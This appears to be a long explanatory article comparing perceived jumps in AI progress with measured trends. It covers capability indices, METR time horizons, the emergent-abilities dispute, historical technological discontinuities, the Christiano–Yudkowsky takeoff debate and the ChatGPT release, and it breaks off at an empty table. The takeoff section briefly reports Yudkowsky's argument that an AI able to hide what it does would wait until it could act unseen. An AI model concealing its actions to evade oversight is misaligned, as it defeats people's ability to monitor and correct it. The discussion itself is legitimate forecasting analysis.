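# Perceived jumps and measured trends in AI progress, and their effect on forecasts and policy

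## What counts as a jump in AI progress, and how it is measured

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is the growth over time in what AI systems can do. Researchers track it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks, and with estimates of the computing power developers use for training. Most other people track it through news of releases and the models they happen to try. These two approaches often give different impressions of how much AI has improved over the same few months.

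Many users and commentators considered GPT-5 a flop when OpenAI released it in August 2025, but its measured performance was close to earlier trends. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines scores from 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability, on which the best models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year. OpenAI's earlier model o3 scored 2.51 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, a gain of 0.14 units. At the earlier rate, the gain over the not quite four months between the two releases would have been about 0.17 units. The evaluation group METR measures the length of software task that a model can complete. This rose from 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 to 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, according to figures in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), posted on the forum LessWrong. A doubling every seven months, METR's first estimate of the trend, would have given 2 hours 13 minutes.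 A doubling every four months, which fits models from 2024 onwards better, would have given almost three hours.

### Jumps, changes of pace and threshold effects

"Sudden" progress can mean at least three things. One is a *jump*, a one-off rise in the level of a measure above its past trend. The research group AI Impacts calls this a discontinuity and measures its size in years of progress at the past rate. Its example in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human breadth) is computer chess in 2007, when the best rating rose by slightly more than five years' worth of progress at once. AI trends are steep enough that months are a more convenient unit than years.

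In an invented example, the best score on an index is 100 in January and has been rising by 12 points a year, so on trend it would reach 106 in July. That month, a company releases a model that scores 112, which is 6 points above trend. At 12 points a year, a 6-point gain takes six months, so the model is six months ahead of trend.

A *change of pace* is a lasting change in the slope. The table extends the invented index under each possibility. The jump occurs in month 6, and in the last column the slope is doubled from month 6 onwards.

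| Month | Old trend | Jump | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 106 | 112 | 106 |
| 12 | 112 | 118 | 118 |
| 18 | 118 | 124 | 130 |
| 24 | 124 | 130 | 142 |

In month 12 the jump and the change of pace give the same score, six months ahead of trend. That score alone doesn't show whether the lead will stay at six months or keep growing. A jump and a change of pace can also happen together. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability. On three of them the best description was two separate lines, one for ordinary language models and a higher, steeper one for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

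A *threshold effect* is a sudden change in usefulness, or in a pass/fail result, when a steadily improving skill reaches the level a task requires. For example, a programmer who has to check every line of an AI system's code saves little time by using it. If the error rate keeps falling gradually, it eventually becomes low enough that the programmer can stop checking, and the system suddenly saves much more time. That change is real, even though a graph of the error rate would show no jump at that point.

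### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Single benchmarks wear out. Models reach the top score within a year or two, often sooner, and after that the benchmark no longer separates them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by joining many benchmarks into one long scale. It borrows item response theory, which testing bodies developed to compare students who had sat different exams. The central formula, in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is a logistic curve:

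expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, so a model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope α, which psychometricians call discrimination, is how quickly the score climbs as ability passes the difficulty level. Epoch compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, compared with about 13 on ARC-AGI.

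Epoch joins the benchmarks through models that have been tested on more than one. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and one model scores 73% on the older and 27% on the newer. By the formula, the model's ability is 10 points above the older benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the newer one's, so the newer benchmark is 20 points harder. If a second model, tested only on the newer one, scores 50%, its ability is 10 points above the first model's. Epoch solves for all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once, and reports a range of plausible values around each model's score. Epoch AI's *Overview* gives the number of benchmarks as 41. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force the trend over time to be smooth.

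Epoch chose the scale arbitrarily, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A lead stated in months is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which trend was used, since a model that beats expectations by 6 points is about five months ahead by the newer trend and a full year ahead by the older one.

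A single number can summarise a model's ability reasonably well, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different fields, compared with 0.79 within a field. But Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than their general score predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. A specialised model can also be excellent at its specialty and still get a low ECI. Developers can aim their training at well-known benchmarks, which inflates the index, and the benchmarks in the index lean towards mathematics and reasoning.

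The index is also unreliable for detecting changes in the pace of progress. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the speed of progress, and with moderate noise their method detected it within two or three months. When they simulated progress with no acceleration, the method falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Epoch has since changed how it fits the index, so the exact rates may be different now. But a few months of scores still include only a handful of record-setting models, which is too few to estimate a trend reliably.

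### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure that is easier to picture, based on how long tasks take people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR has more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose success a computer can check. For most of them, it pays skilled professionals to do the task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then gives the AI model tools, runs it six times on each task, and fits a logistic curve to the results, in which the chance of success falls as task length rises. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

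METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the general formula. For a success rate p,

horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness with which success falls off as tasks get longer. For 80% success the bracket comes to 1/4. With β equal to 1, a model that manages four-hour tasks half the time manages one-hour tasks four times out of five. GPT-5's curve was flatter than that: 2 hours 17 minutes at 50%, and 25 minutes at 80%.

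A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long the model works alone. The model usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person. Its chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, and is not 50% on each, as people often assume. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

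Horizon estimates become less precise as models improve, because few of the tasks are long enough to challenge them. *How to game the METR plot* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Small statistical choices also matter more as models improve. When METR corrected a modelling mistake in March 2026, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, and those of earlier models fell by less. The 80% horizon is also a less independent check than it looks, because the fitted curve has only two parameters. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) acknowledges that a model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a flatter curve and therefore a shorter 80% horizon.

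METR's tasks are tidy and need no knowledge of a particular company or codebase, so METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Its full title also includes the words "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities kept growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

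A day later the writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had released on their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer than the companies' figures. Much of that gap is to be expected, because METR has long said that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs, and because Naam is testing other people's extrapolations rather than METR's measurements. Naam also found that between June and October the horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than the extrapolation. If that holds up, horizons on real work differ from those on the test suite in growth rate as well as level, so dividing by a constant would not correct the extrapolations.

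### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, used to train a model. It is the steadiest of the three series. According to Epoch AI's November figures, it has grown fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. In an earlier summary, Epoch gave a 90% interval of four- to sixfold and named Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The growth comes from more chips working in parallel, longer training runs and better chips.

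Training compute is a measure of input and doesn't capture how efficiently developers use it, which keeps improving. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, though their estimates for individual model families range from no improvement to fiftyfold. A new training method can improve ability without any jump in the compute series. The series also leaves out the compute that models use while answering, which reasoning models use heavily. Recent data are sparse because companies disclose little about their closed models, a gap that came up in the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

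### The missing unit

A more basic objection is that no scale of capability has a natural unit. A rise from 10 to 11 degrees Celsius is the same size as a rise from 30 to 31, but nobody has shown that a point of ECI or an hour of time horizon represents the same difference in capability everywhere on its scale.

In the ECI, the distances between models depend on the logistic formula. On every benchmark, this formula counts a rise from 27% to 50% as the same gain in ability as a rise from 50% to 73%. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well, and it would barely change the ranking of models but would widen some gaps and narrow others. Intelligence tests have the same weakness. A person with an IQ of 130 very probably does better on the tests than one with an IQ of 115, but the size of the gap, 15 points, is set by convention.

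Treating time horizons as amounts of ability gives strange results, even though hours are real units. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released less than four months later, had one two and a half hours longer. Measured in hours, those few months brought more progress than the entire history of computing up to GPT-5. Any quantity that keeps doubling behaves like this, so most analysts plot the logarithm. The logarithm of the horizon closely tracks the capability scale of Ho and colleagues (R² = 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit), and when the ECI launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. The exponential curve and the less alarming straight line therefore largely show the same observations on different scales.

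Epoch AI says its scale is linear, meaning that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on it, but grants that other things people care about may not rise at the same rate. A harder problem is that benchmarks and models influence each other. Researchers write new tests to distinguish between current models. If those tests have steeper slopes, or favour skills that developers have just been training, the index can start to rise faster without a matching change in broader ability.

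This objection is less of a problem for jumps measured in months. That measure depends only on when the old trend would have reached the new score, and stretching the scale stretches the trend and the score together. The choice of scale matters only when someone has to extend the old trend beyond the data, so an estimated lead of three months is more reliable than one of three years. The objection applies more strongly to claims that progress has sped up or slowed down, because a trend that is straight on one scale can curve on another.

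### How a score can create a jump

Even steady progress produces jumps on some tests. At 14 ECI points a year, successive models would go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI in about eleven months, but the same rise on WeirdML would take two and a half years. Part of the difference comes from how much the questions vary in difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a test whose questions are all about equally hard is very sensitive to progress near that level and insensitive elsewhere, so scores stay near the floor, rise quickly and then level off.

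Tasks with many steps make the effect stronger. Suppose a task needs 10 correct steps in a row and the model gets each one right with probability p. The chance of finishing is p to the power 10:

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

A model that gets each step right with probability 0.80 looks hopeless at the whole task and a model at 0.99 looks dependable, though a test of single steps would show a rise of only 19 percentage points. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that one error ruins the task. Models that notice and repair their own mistakes do better. The single-step improvement also looks large if the same table is read in errors, which fall from one step in five to one in a hundred, so the apparent size of the improvement depends on the unit used.

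This arithmetic was at the centre of a dispute over "emergent abilities". In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues used the term for abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have, so that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They collected dozens of cases, including arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers in OpenAI's GPT-3 family, where performance stayed near zero across a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). People who worried about AI risk paid attention because a dangerous ability might appear in the same way.

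Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps looked sharp mostly because of how answers were scored. On BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the reported cases appeared under two metrics, one of which gives credit only when the whole answer matches exactly. A five-digit sum with one wrong digit counts as a total failure, so if a model gets each digit right with probability p, its score is roughly p to the power of the answer's length. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, the improvement became gradual. They also produced "emergence" in image models by choosing a harsh enough metric. Wei and colleagues had already warned in their own paper that exact matching could disguise gradual gains.

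Later replies narrowed the disagreement but did not end it. Wei argued in a 2023 blog post that people want the exact answer in arithmetic, so partial credit for a near miss doesn't measure what they need. This is the same threshold effect, but with the threshold set by users' needs. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues plotted performance against a model's average error in predicting text. On some tasks, models stayed at chance level until that error fell below a certain point, even under smooth metrics. The choice of metric therefore accounts for many of the sharp curves, probably most of those in the original collection, but not all of them.

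The mirage argument is of limited use to a forecaster, because a smooth curve found afterwards with the right metric doesn't help someone who had only a row of zeros beforehand. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extending trends works for tasks that AI can already do passably and fails for those it cannot do at all. As evidence, Erdil cites a 2016 table of what AI could do, by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, which does not include programming or mathematics. The ECI has a similar problem. When every model scores close to zero on a new benchmark, Ho and colleagues note, the fit tends to overstate how hard the benchmark is, and a forecast that relies on it will probably give too late a date.

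### Separate releases and occasional users

Companies release models at intervals, so the public sees even steady progress as a series of jumps. If two companies both improve by 14 ECI points a year, the one that releases every three months gains 3.5 points per release, while the one that releases once a year gains all 14 at once and makes a bigger impression. Frequent releases can also mislead, by making progress look faster than it is. To guard against this, Epoch reran its 2026 analysis with the gaps between releases filled in.

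The size of the jump also depends on which model a user had before. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 in March 2023 and GPT-5, at its high setting, scored 2.65. Before GPT-5 was released, o3 had already made 87% of that gain. Users who switched to GPT-5 from o3 got about three months' worth of progress, while those who switched from GPT-4o, which scored 1.77, got more than a year and a half's worth. Careful measurements rarely arrive in time to settle how large a jump was, because a METR evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks and some prominent models never get one.

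Most people try new AI models far less often than companies release them. In early 2025 the Pew Research Center found that about a third of American adults had ever used ChatGPT. Someone who tried a chatbot once, got a poor answer and gave up will keep judging AI by that model until they try another. If they come back after eighteen months, they see about 21 ECI points of progress at once, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

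## Sudden jumps in the history of technology and the argument about AI takeoff

Scoring rules, release schedules and long gaps between uses can all make steady progress look sudden. Some technologies have also made real jumps, and AI Impacts spent several years collecting examples to help estimate how likely AI is to do the same. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives results for 37 technological trends, or 38 by the count on the project's main page. Ten events each advanced at least one trend by more than a century's worth of progress at its past rate. Five more produced clear jumps of between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 were at least ten years ahead of the best guess, but the earlier data were so noisy or sparse that this wasn't very surprising.

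The ten events include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, nuclear weapons and the intercontinental ballistic missile. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half to twice the power of TNT per unit of weight. The nuclear weapons of 1945 were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure, about 7,000 years ahead of the trend.

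AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how researchers gathered around ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. They kept the ones for which they could find data. For each new record, they calculated a past rate of progress, usually the average between the previous record and some earlier one, and treated the past trend as linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else. They divided the new progress by that rate and subtracted the years that had passed. AI Impacts called a jump "robust" if a researcher judged that the new point was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

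### The *Great Eastern*

The choice of past trend can greatly change the answer, and ship size is the best example. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship *Great Eastern* (1858) measured 22,990 tons by the formula then used for cargo capacity. AI Impacts had no long data series for ships in general, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's largest battleships. The largest of these had been the *Duke of Wellington* (1852), at 3,759 tons.

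AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* puts the *Great Eastern* 416 years ahead of an exponential trend. The ship was about six times the size of the *Duke of Wellington*, or 2.6 doublings, so a 416-year lead implies that the record size had been doubling roughly every 160 years. An exponential trend that starts from the 1804 record of 2,530 tons doubles about every 84 years and puts the ship only about 214 years ahead.

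Neither exponential fits well, because naval ships had been growing faster and faster. A hyperbola fits better:

tonnage = (1 / (c × year + d))^(1/3)

With c and d fitted to the data, the denominator reaches zero in about 1869, and the predicted tonnage becomes infinite. The curve therefore predicts a ship of any size by 1869, so a ship from 1858 can't be more than 11 years ahead of it. By weight, the leads are 407 years on the exponential and about 13 on the hyperbola. The lead also depends on how size is measured. Nuño Sempere, who investigated the ship independently in *Discontinuous Progress*, used length, by which it was not quite twice as big as its predecessors, and got a lead of about 40 years.

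An analyst in 1858 who trusted the better-fitting curve would have thought the *Great Eastern* was nearly on trend, but would have been badly wrong about later ships, because shipbuilders took about forty years to build a larger one. A good fit to past data therefore doesn't settle which curve to use, and a claim that an AI model is a certain number of months ahead of trend means little without specifying the curve.

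### How often jumps happen

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015) found that 32% of the trends it studied had at least one robust jump equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. Each trend had such a jump about once per thousand years on average, which at face value implies a 1% chance in any given decade. But people had suggested these trends because they looked sudden, so the investigation treats the results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends.

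Even as a bound, this result is of little use for judging AI progress from one release to the next. AI Impacts ignored jumps of less than ten years' progress. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, ten years' progress would be 140 points, seven times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A model six months ahead of trend would be big news but would fall far below the study's threshold. The study is evidence against expecting enormous jumps by default, but it doesn't show how common small ones are.

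Grace found the jumps mostly in product features that are good to have but aren't the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. Trends in such features had 4.6 jumps each on average, counting the less robust ones, against 0.7 for the other measures. The *Great Eastern*, which was a jump in ship size, never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. Nuclear weapons were a vast jump in explosive power per unit of weight but not clearly in explosive power per dollar. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

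Jumps also tended to coincide with changes of pace. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them at least one such change came with a jump. When a new family of superconductors arrived in the 1980s, one of them was 140 years ahead of trend, and the annual rise in the record temperature then went from 0.41 degrees to 5.7. Grace suggests that a jump is therefore a warning of more fast progress, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Some of the overlap comes from the method. AI Impacts generally did not recognise a faster trend as new until its third point, so if the change of pace was steep enough, the first points would count as jumps.

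Several of the largest jumps were threshold effects. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed that record-holding ocean liners reached in 1909. It would have been about six years ahead of the ships if it could have crossed the Atlantic, but it didn't have the range. For sixteen years planes got faster without affecting the record for crossing the ocean. Then in 1919 a plane with enough range crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Missiles are similar, because a ballistic missile has to travel extremely fast to reach another continent. Grace points out that someone watching rockets, rather than the speed record they were about to break, could have predicted that jump.

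### Chess and Go

Chess has unusually good data. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) rates programs by playing them against each other on standard hardware. *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (Our World in Data, 2024) draws on these ratings for its record from 1985 to 2023. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player who is d points stronger than an opponent should score 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game. The event that most impressed the public was in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but the SSDF trend changed little that year.

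The one noticeable jump in the trend, equal to five years of progress in 2007, attracted far less attention. A second analysis, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, dates the jump to 2008 and puts it at four years of progress. Part of the jump came from a change in the test. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that the SSDF had introduced faster computers at the same time as a strong new program, Rybka 3. The average program on the list gained about 120 points, enough to score two thirds of the points against an opponent at its old rating. Two other rating lists that had kept their old hardware also recorded large jumps, though about 120 points smaller, so the new software was also a real advance.

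How impressive the long, straight line of Elo ratings looks depends on the scale. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) took it as a sign that exponential growth in computing power can produce merely linear gains in performance. Some readers replied that steady Elo gains are exponential improvement. They are when measured in odds, since every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten.

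In Go, the surprise was much greater. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. People in the field had widely expected this to take another decade. But a result that comes a decade earlier than experts expected isn't necessarily a decade ahead of the measured trend. Go programs had already been improving quickly, and by 2011 Zen was stronger than the vast majority of hobbyists.

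AlphaGo was clearly better than the programs before it, but no sound figure exists for how many years ahead of trend it was. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* notes that the early ratings are poor because programs seldom played in human tournaments. Differences in hardware are a bigger problem. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, programs at a November 2014 event ran on two-core laptops, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors against Fan Hui. *Performance Trends in AI* (Constantin, 2017) likewise notes that AlphaGo outperformed earlier programs but also used far more hardware and data. AI Impacts listed Go ratings "adjusted for hardware" as a possible jump worth checking, but Go isn't among the trends in its published results.

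Heavy spending can bring a result forward. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* estimates that AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, needed one-eighth as much compute to reach the level that AlphaGo Zero had reached a year earlier. At that rate, a company willing to spend eight times the usual amount gets its result about a year early. Some of AlphaGo's lead probably came from heavy spending, and some came from better methods, but nobody has established how much came from each.

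AI Impacts studied one other AI trend, image recognition. AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend in the ImageNet contest, which had been running for just two years.

Researchers' incentives may help explain why such curves look smooth. Ryan Greenblatt argues in *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* that people stop tuning a new method once it beats the record, because beating the record gets a paper noticed. Greenblatt's example is batch normalisation, a technique that later image models would do much worse without. The paper that introduced it lowered the best error rate on ImageNet only from 4.94% to 4.82%. A large advance can therefore improve the benchmark only slightly at first, with the rest of the gain appearing later in other people's work. Greenblatt grants that residual networks, by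 contrast, seem to have beaten the record by a wide margin. One commenter saw little reason for the incentives to change before human-level AI, since plenty of people would still be working hard for tiny improvements. I expect the effect to be weaker in a company that builds a model for its own use and has no record to beat.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

These histories matter to a long-running argument about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI. The economist Robin Hanson defended the view that takeoff would be gradual early on, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano later took over that role, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. The best-known opponent of this view is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

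Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so someone should build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one. The slightly worse AI would already be very valuable and would change the world nearly as much, so the world would be visibly changing before the most powerful systems arrived. Financial incentives strengthen the argument, because if a project can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have profited by spending half as much on an AI that would only transform it.

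Human evolution looks like a counterexample, because humans went to the Moon and chimpanzees, with similar brains, did nothing comparable. Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. Because AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, they should find the kind of profitable intermediate versions that evolution did not produce.

AI Impacts also argues that a technology may jump when people invest heavily to reach a valuable threshold. Suppose guns were a hundred times more valuable if their bullets went just over 500 metres a second, and existing guns reached only 100. Manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times the old cost to reach the higher speed. Bullet speed might then jump, but value for money wouldn't, because the better gun would cost so much more. AI Impacts admits that this is theory and that its main evidence is nuclear weapons.

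In a published discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay line by line. He accepts that there will always be a slightly worse version of a technology, but denies that its effects must be only slightly smaller. He argues that AlphaGo contained little that was new compared with earlier AI but still broke the trend in playing strength, and that an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost did.

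In a nuclear reactor, feedback can turn a tiny difference into an enormous one. Each generation of neutrons is k times the size of the last. After 10,000 generations, a reaction that started with a million neutrons has about 45 if k is 0.999 and about 22 billion if k is 1.001. Yudkowsky expects something similar once AI is good enough to improve itself. AI Impacts replies that feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough, for long enough, to dominate everything else, so expecting this one to do so requires a special argument. By 2026 AI companies were publishing figures on how much AI speeds up their own research, a kind of evidence this dispute had lacked.

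Yudkowsky also gives reasons why the intermediate stages might exist without people noticing them or learning much from them. Regulation and slow adoption could limit early systems' effect on the economy. An AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would also have reason to behave well and wait, while one that could hide everything could act.

The underlying disagreement is about whether any simple improvement with huge effects remains undiscovered. In a discussion of this question with Yudkowsky, Christiano said that the more people have searched an area, the more work it usually takes to do much better, and that this is a very strong regularity in big industries such as machine learning. Yudkowsky thinks human evolution shows that a small change in design can bring many abilities at once.

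The history of flight partly supports both Yudkowsky and Christiano. Earlier records for crossing the Atlantic gave no sign of the jump that planes would cause, which is Yudkowsky's point about thresholds. But planes had been flying in public for sixteen years by then, and anyone who tracked their range could have seen the jump coming. Christiano's argument works best when observers can see the system that is improving, and it is weaker when a company keeps that system private.

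### No agreed alarm

Visible change might still not lead people to act. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* draws on an experiment in which smoke drifted into a room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but students in groups were much less likely to, because nobody wants to look foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it works because everyone hears it and leaving becomes acceptable. Yudkowsky argues that no event will do this for human-level AI. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* quotes the essay's warning that people who won't act without such a signal will, at best, act too late to help much.

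So far the record mostly supports this. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* notes that people once proposed chess, Go and the Turing test as signs that human-level AI was close, and that AI passed all three without people agreeing that human-level AI was near. But people can react strongly to a new model without agreeing on how close human-level AI is, so the essay's argument about a shared signal doesn't rule out a series of partial responses.

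### Continuous does not mean slow

Progress is "continuous" if it doesn't jump above its earlier path, and "slow" if it takes a long time. Suppose that AI's ability to do research doubles in 12 months and that each later doubling takes half as long as the last. The first ten doublings then take just under 24 months, but the last five of those take about three weeks, and the tenth takes 17 hours. The curve has no gaps, and there is always a slightly worse version first, but eventually it arrives less than a day earlier. This curve is a hyperbola, like the one for ships, and it may likewise reach some limit before it gets very far.

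Progress can also stall after a sudden jump. The Egyptian pyramids were far taller than any earlier building, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

Christiano's "slow" takeoff is fast by ordinary standards. It requires the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% today. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* calls the term misleading for this reason. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter in an AI safety textbook, lists speed and continuity as separate factors.

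The two views of takeoff call for different preparations. If Christiano is right, researchers can test safety methods on weaker systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and governments can learn from the upheaval those systems cause, though Christiano expects this period to last only a few years and thinks it could easily go wrong without preparation. If Yudkowsky is right, the important work has to be finished before there is any clear sign it is needed. Yudkowsky adds that governments may respond badly even to obvious change, citing their handling of Covid. Grace (2018) argues in *Will AI see sudden progress?* that a jump would also make it easier for a small group to take over the world, though this could happen without one.

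Some people conclude from the gradual view that it would be safer to reach human-level AI soon, if that makes the later stages slower and smoother. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the case for this. All of these plans depend on how much time passes between a warning and the danger it warns of. Even if progress is gradual, a law that takes two years to pass is of little use against a problem that becomes obvious three weeks before it causes harm.

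## ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It is the best-known perceived jump in AI, but it added fairly little to what OpenAI's models could do. GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, added much more. Because the releases were only three and a half months apart, surveys from before and after them can't easily separate their effects. The European Union later wrote rules for the models behind chatbots like ChatGPT, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, 44 months after ChatGPT's release.

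### What was new in ChatGPT

ChatGPT is a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5, a model that finished training in early 2022 and that OpenAI then trained further on a smaller set of examples. OpenAI (2022) describes the fine-tuning as nearly the same as for InstructGPT, a model it had released that January. Human trainers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them. Trainers then ranked several possible answers to the same message, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make the chatbot's answers score higher with this second model. The main additions since InstructGPT were the conversational examples and a free website where anyone could type a question.

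In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four people who had worked on the chatbot. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, said standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference in raw ability between ChatGPT and earlier models. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, said developers had had access to the same basic models for almost a year. These accounts are more believable because companies rarely play down their own successes. But they also supported OpenAI's decision to treat the release as carrying no new kind of risk, and the release post includes no benchmark scores to check them against.

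OpenAI's later *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) supports the same conclusion. GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after training on human preferences, which suggests that this kind of training makes a model's existing knowledge easier to access without adding much to it.

Ease of use still matters. Schulman also told Heaven that ChatGPT was better at working out what people wanted, and that users could get what they wanted by going back and forth with it. Earlier models often needed a carefully worded prompt, which kept most people away, so a modest improvement in usability could have a threshold effect and bring in a huge new audience. The people who suddenly found ChatGPT useful weren't mistaken. It had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, according to Gergely Orosz's *Inside OpenAI*, far more than anyone at OpenAI had expected.

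The public also saw several improvements at once. AIwire (2022) reported that OpenAI had never announced GPT-3.5 before ChatGPT came out, so anyone whose impression of the technology came from GPT-3 in 2020 saw two and a half years of progress all together. Some specialists were surprised too. In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022), researchers who had worked on related problems for two decades tested GPT-3.5 on the multiple-choice part of the US bar exam. It did far better than they had expected, reaching a passing rate in two subjects. They thought it quite possible that a model would pass the exam within 18 months, and GPT-4 did so within three months.

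### How far GPT-4 stood above earlier models

OpenAI compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and with the best earlier systems from any developer, including systems tuned specifically for a single benchmark. The scores are out of 100.

| Benchmark | GPT-3.5 | Best earlier system | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
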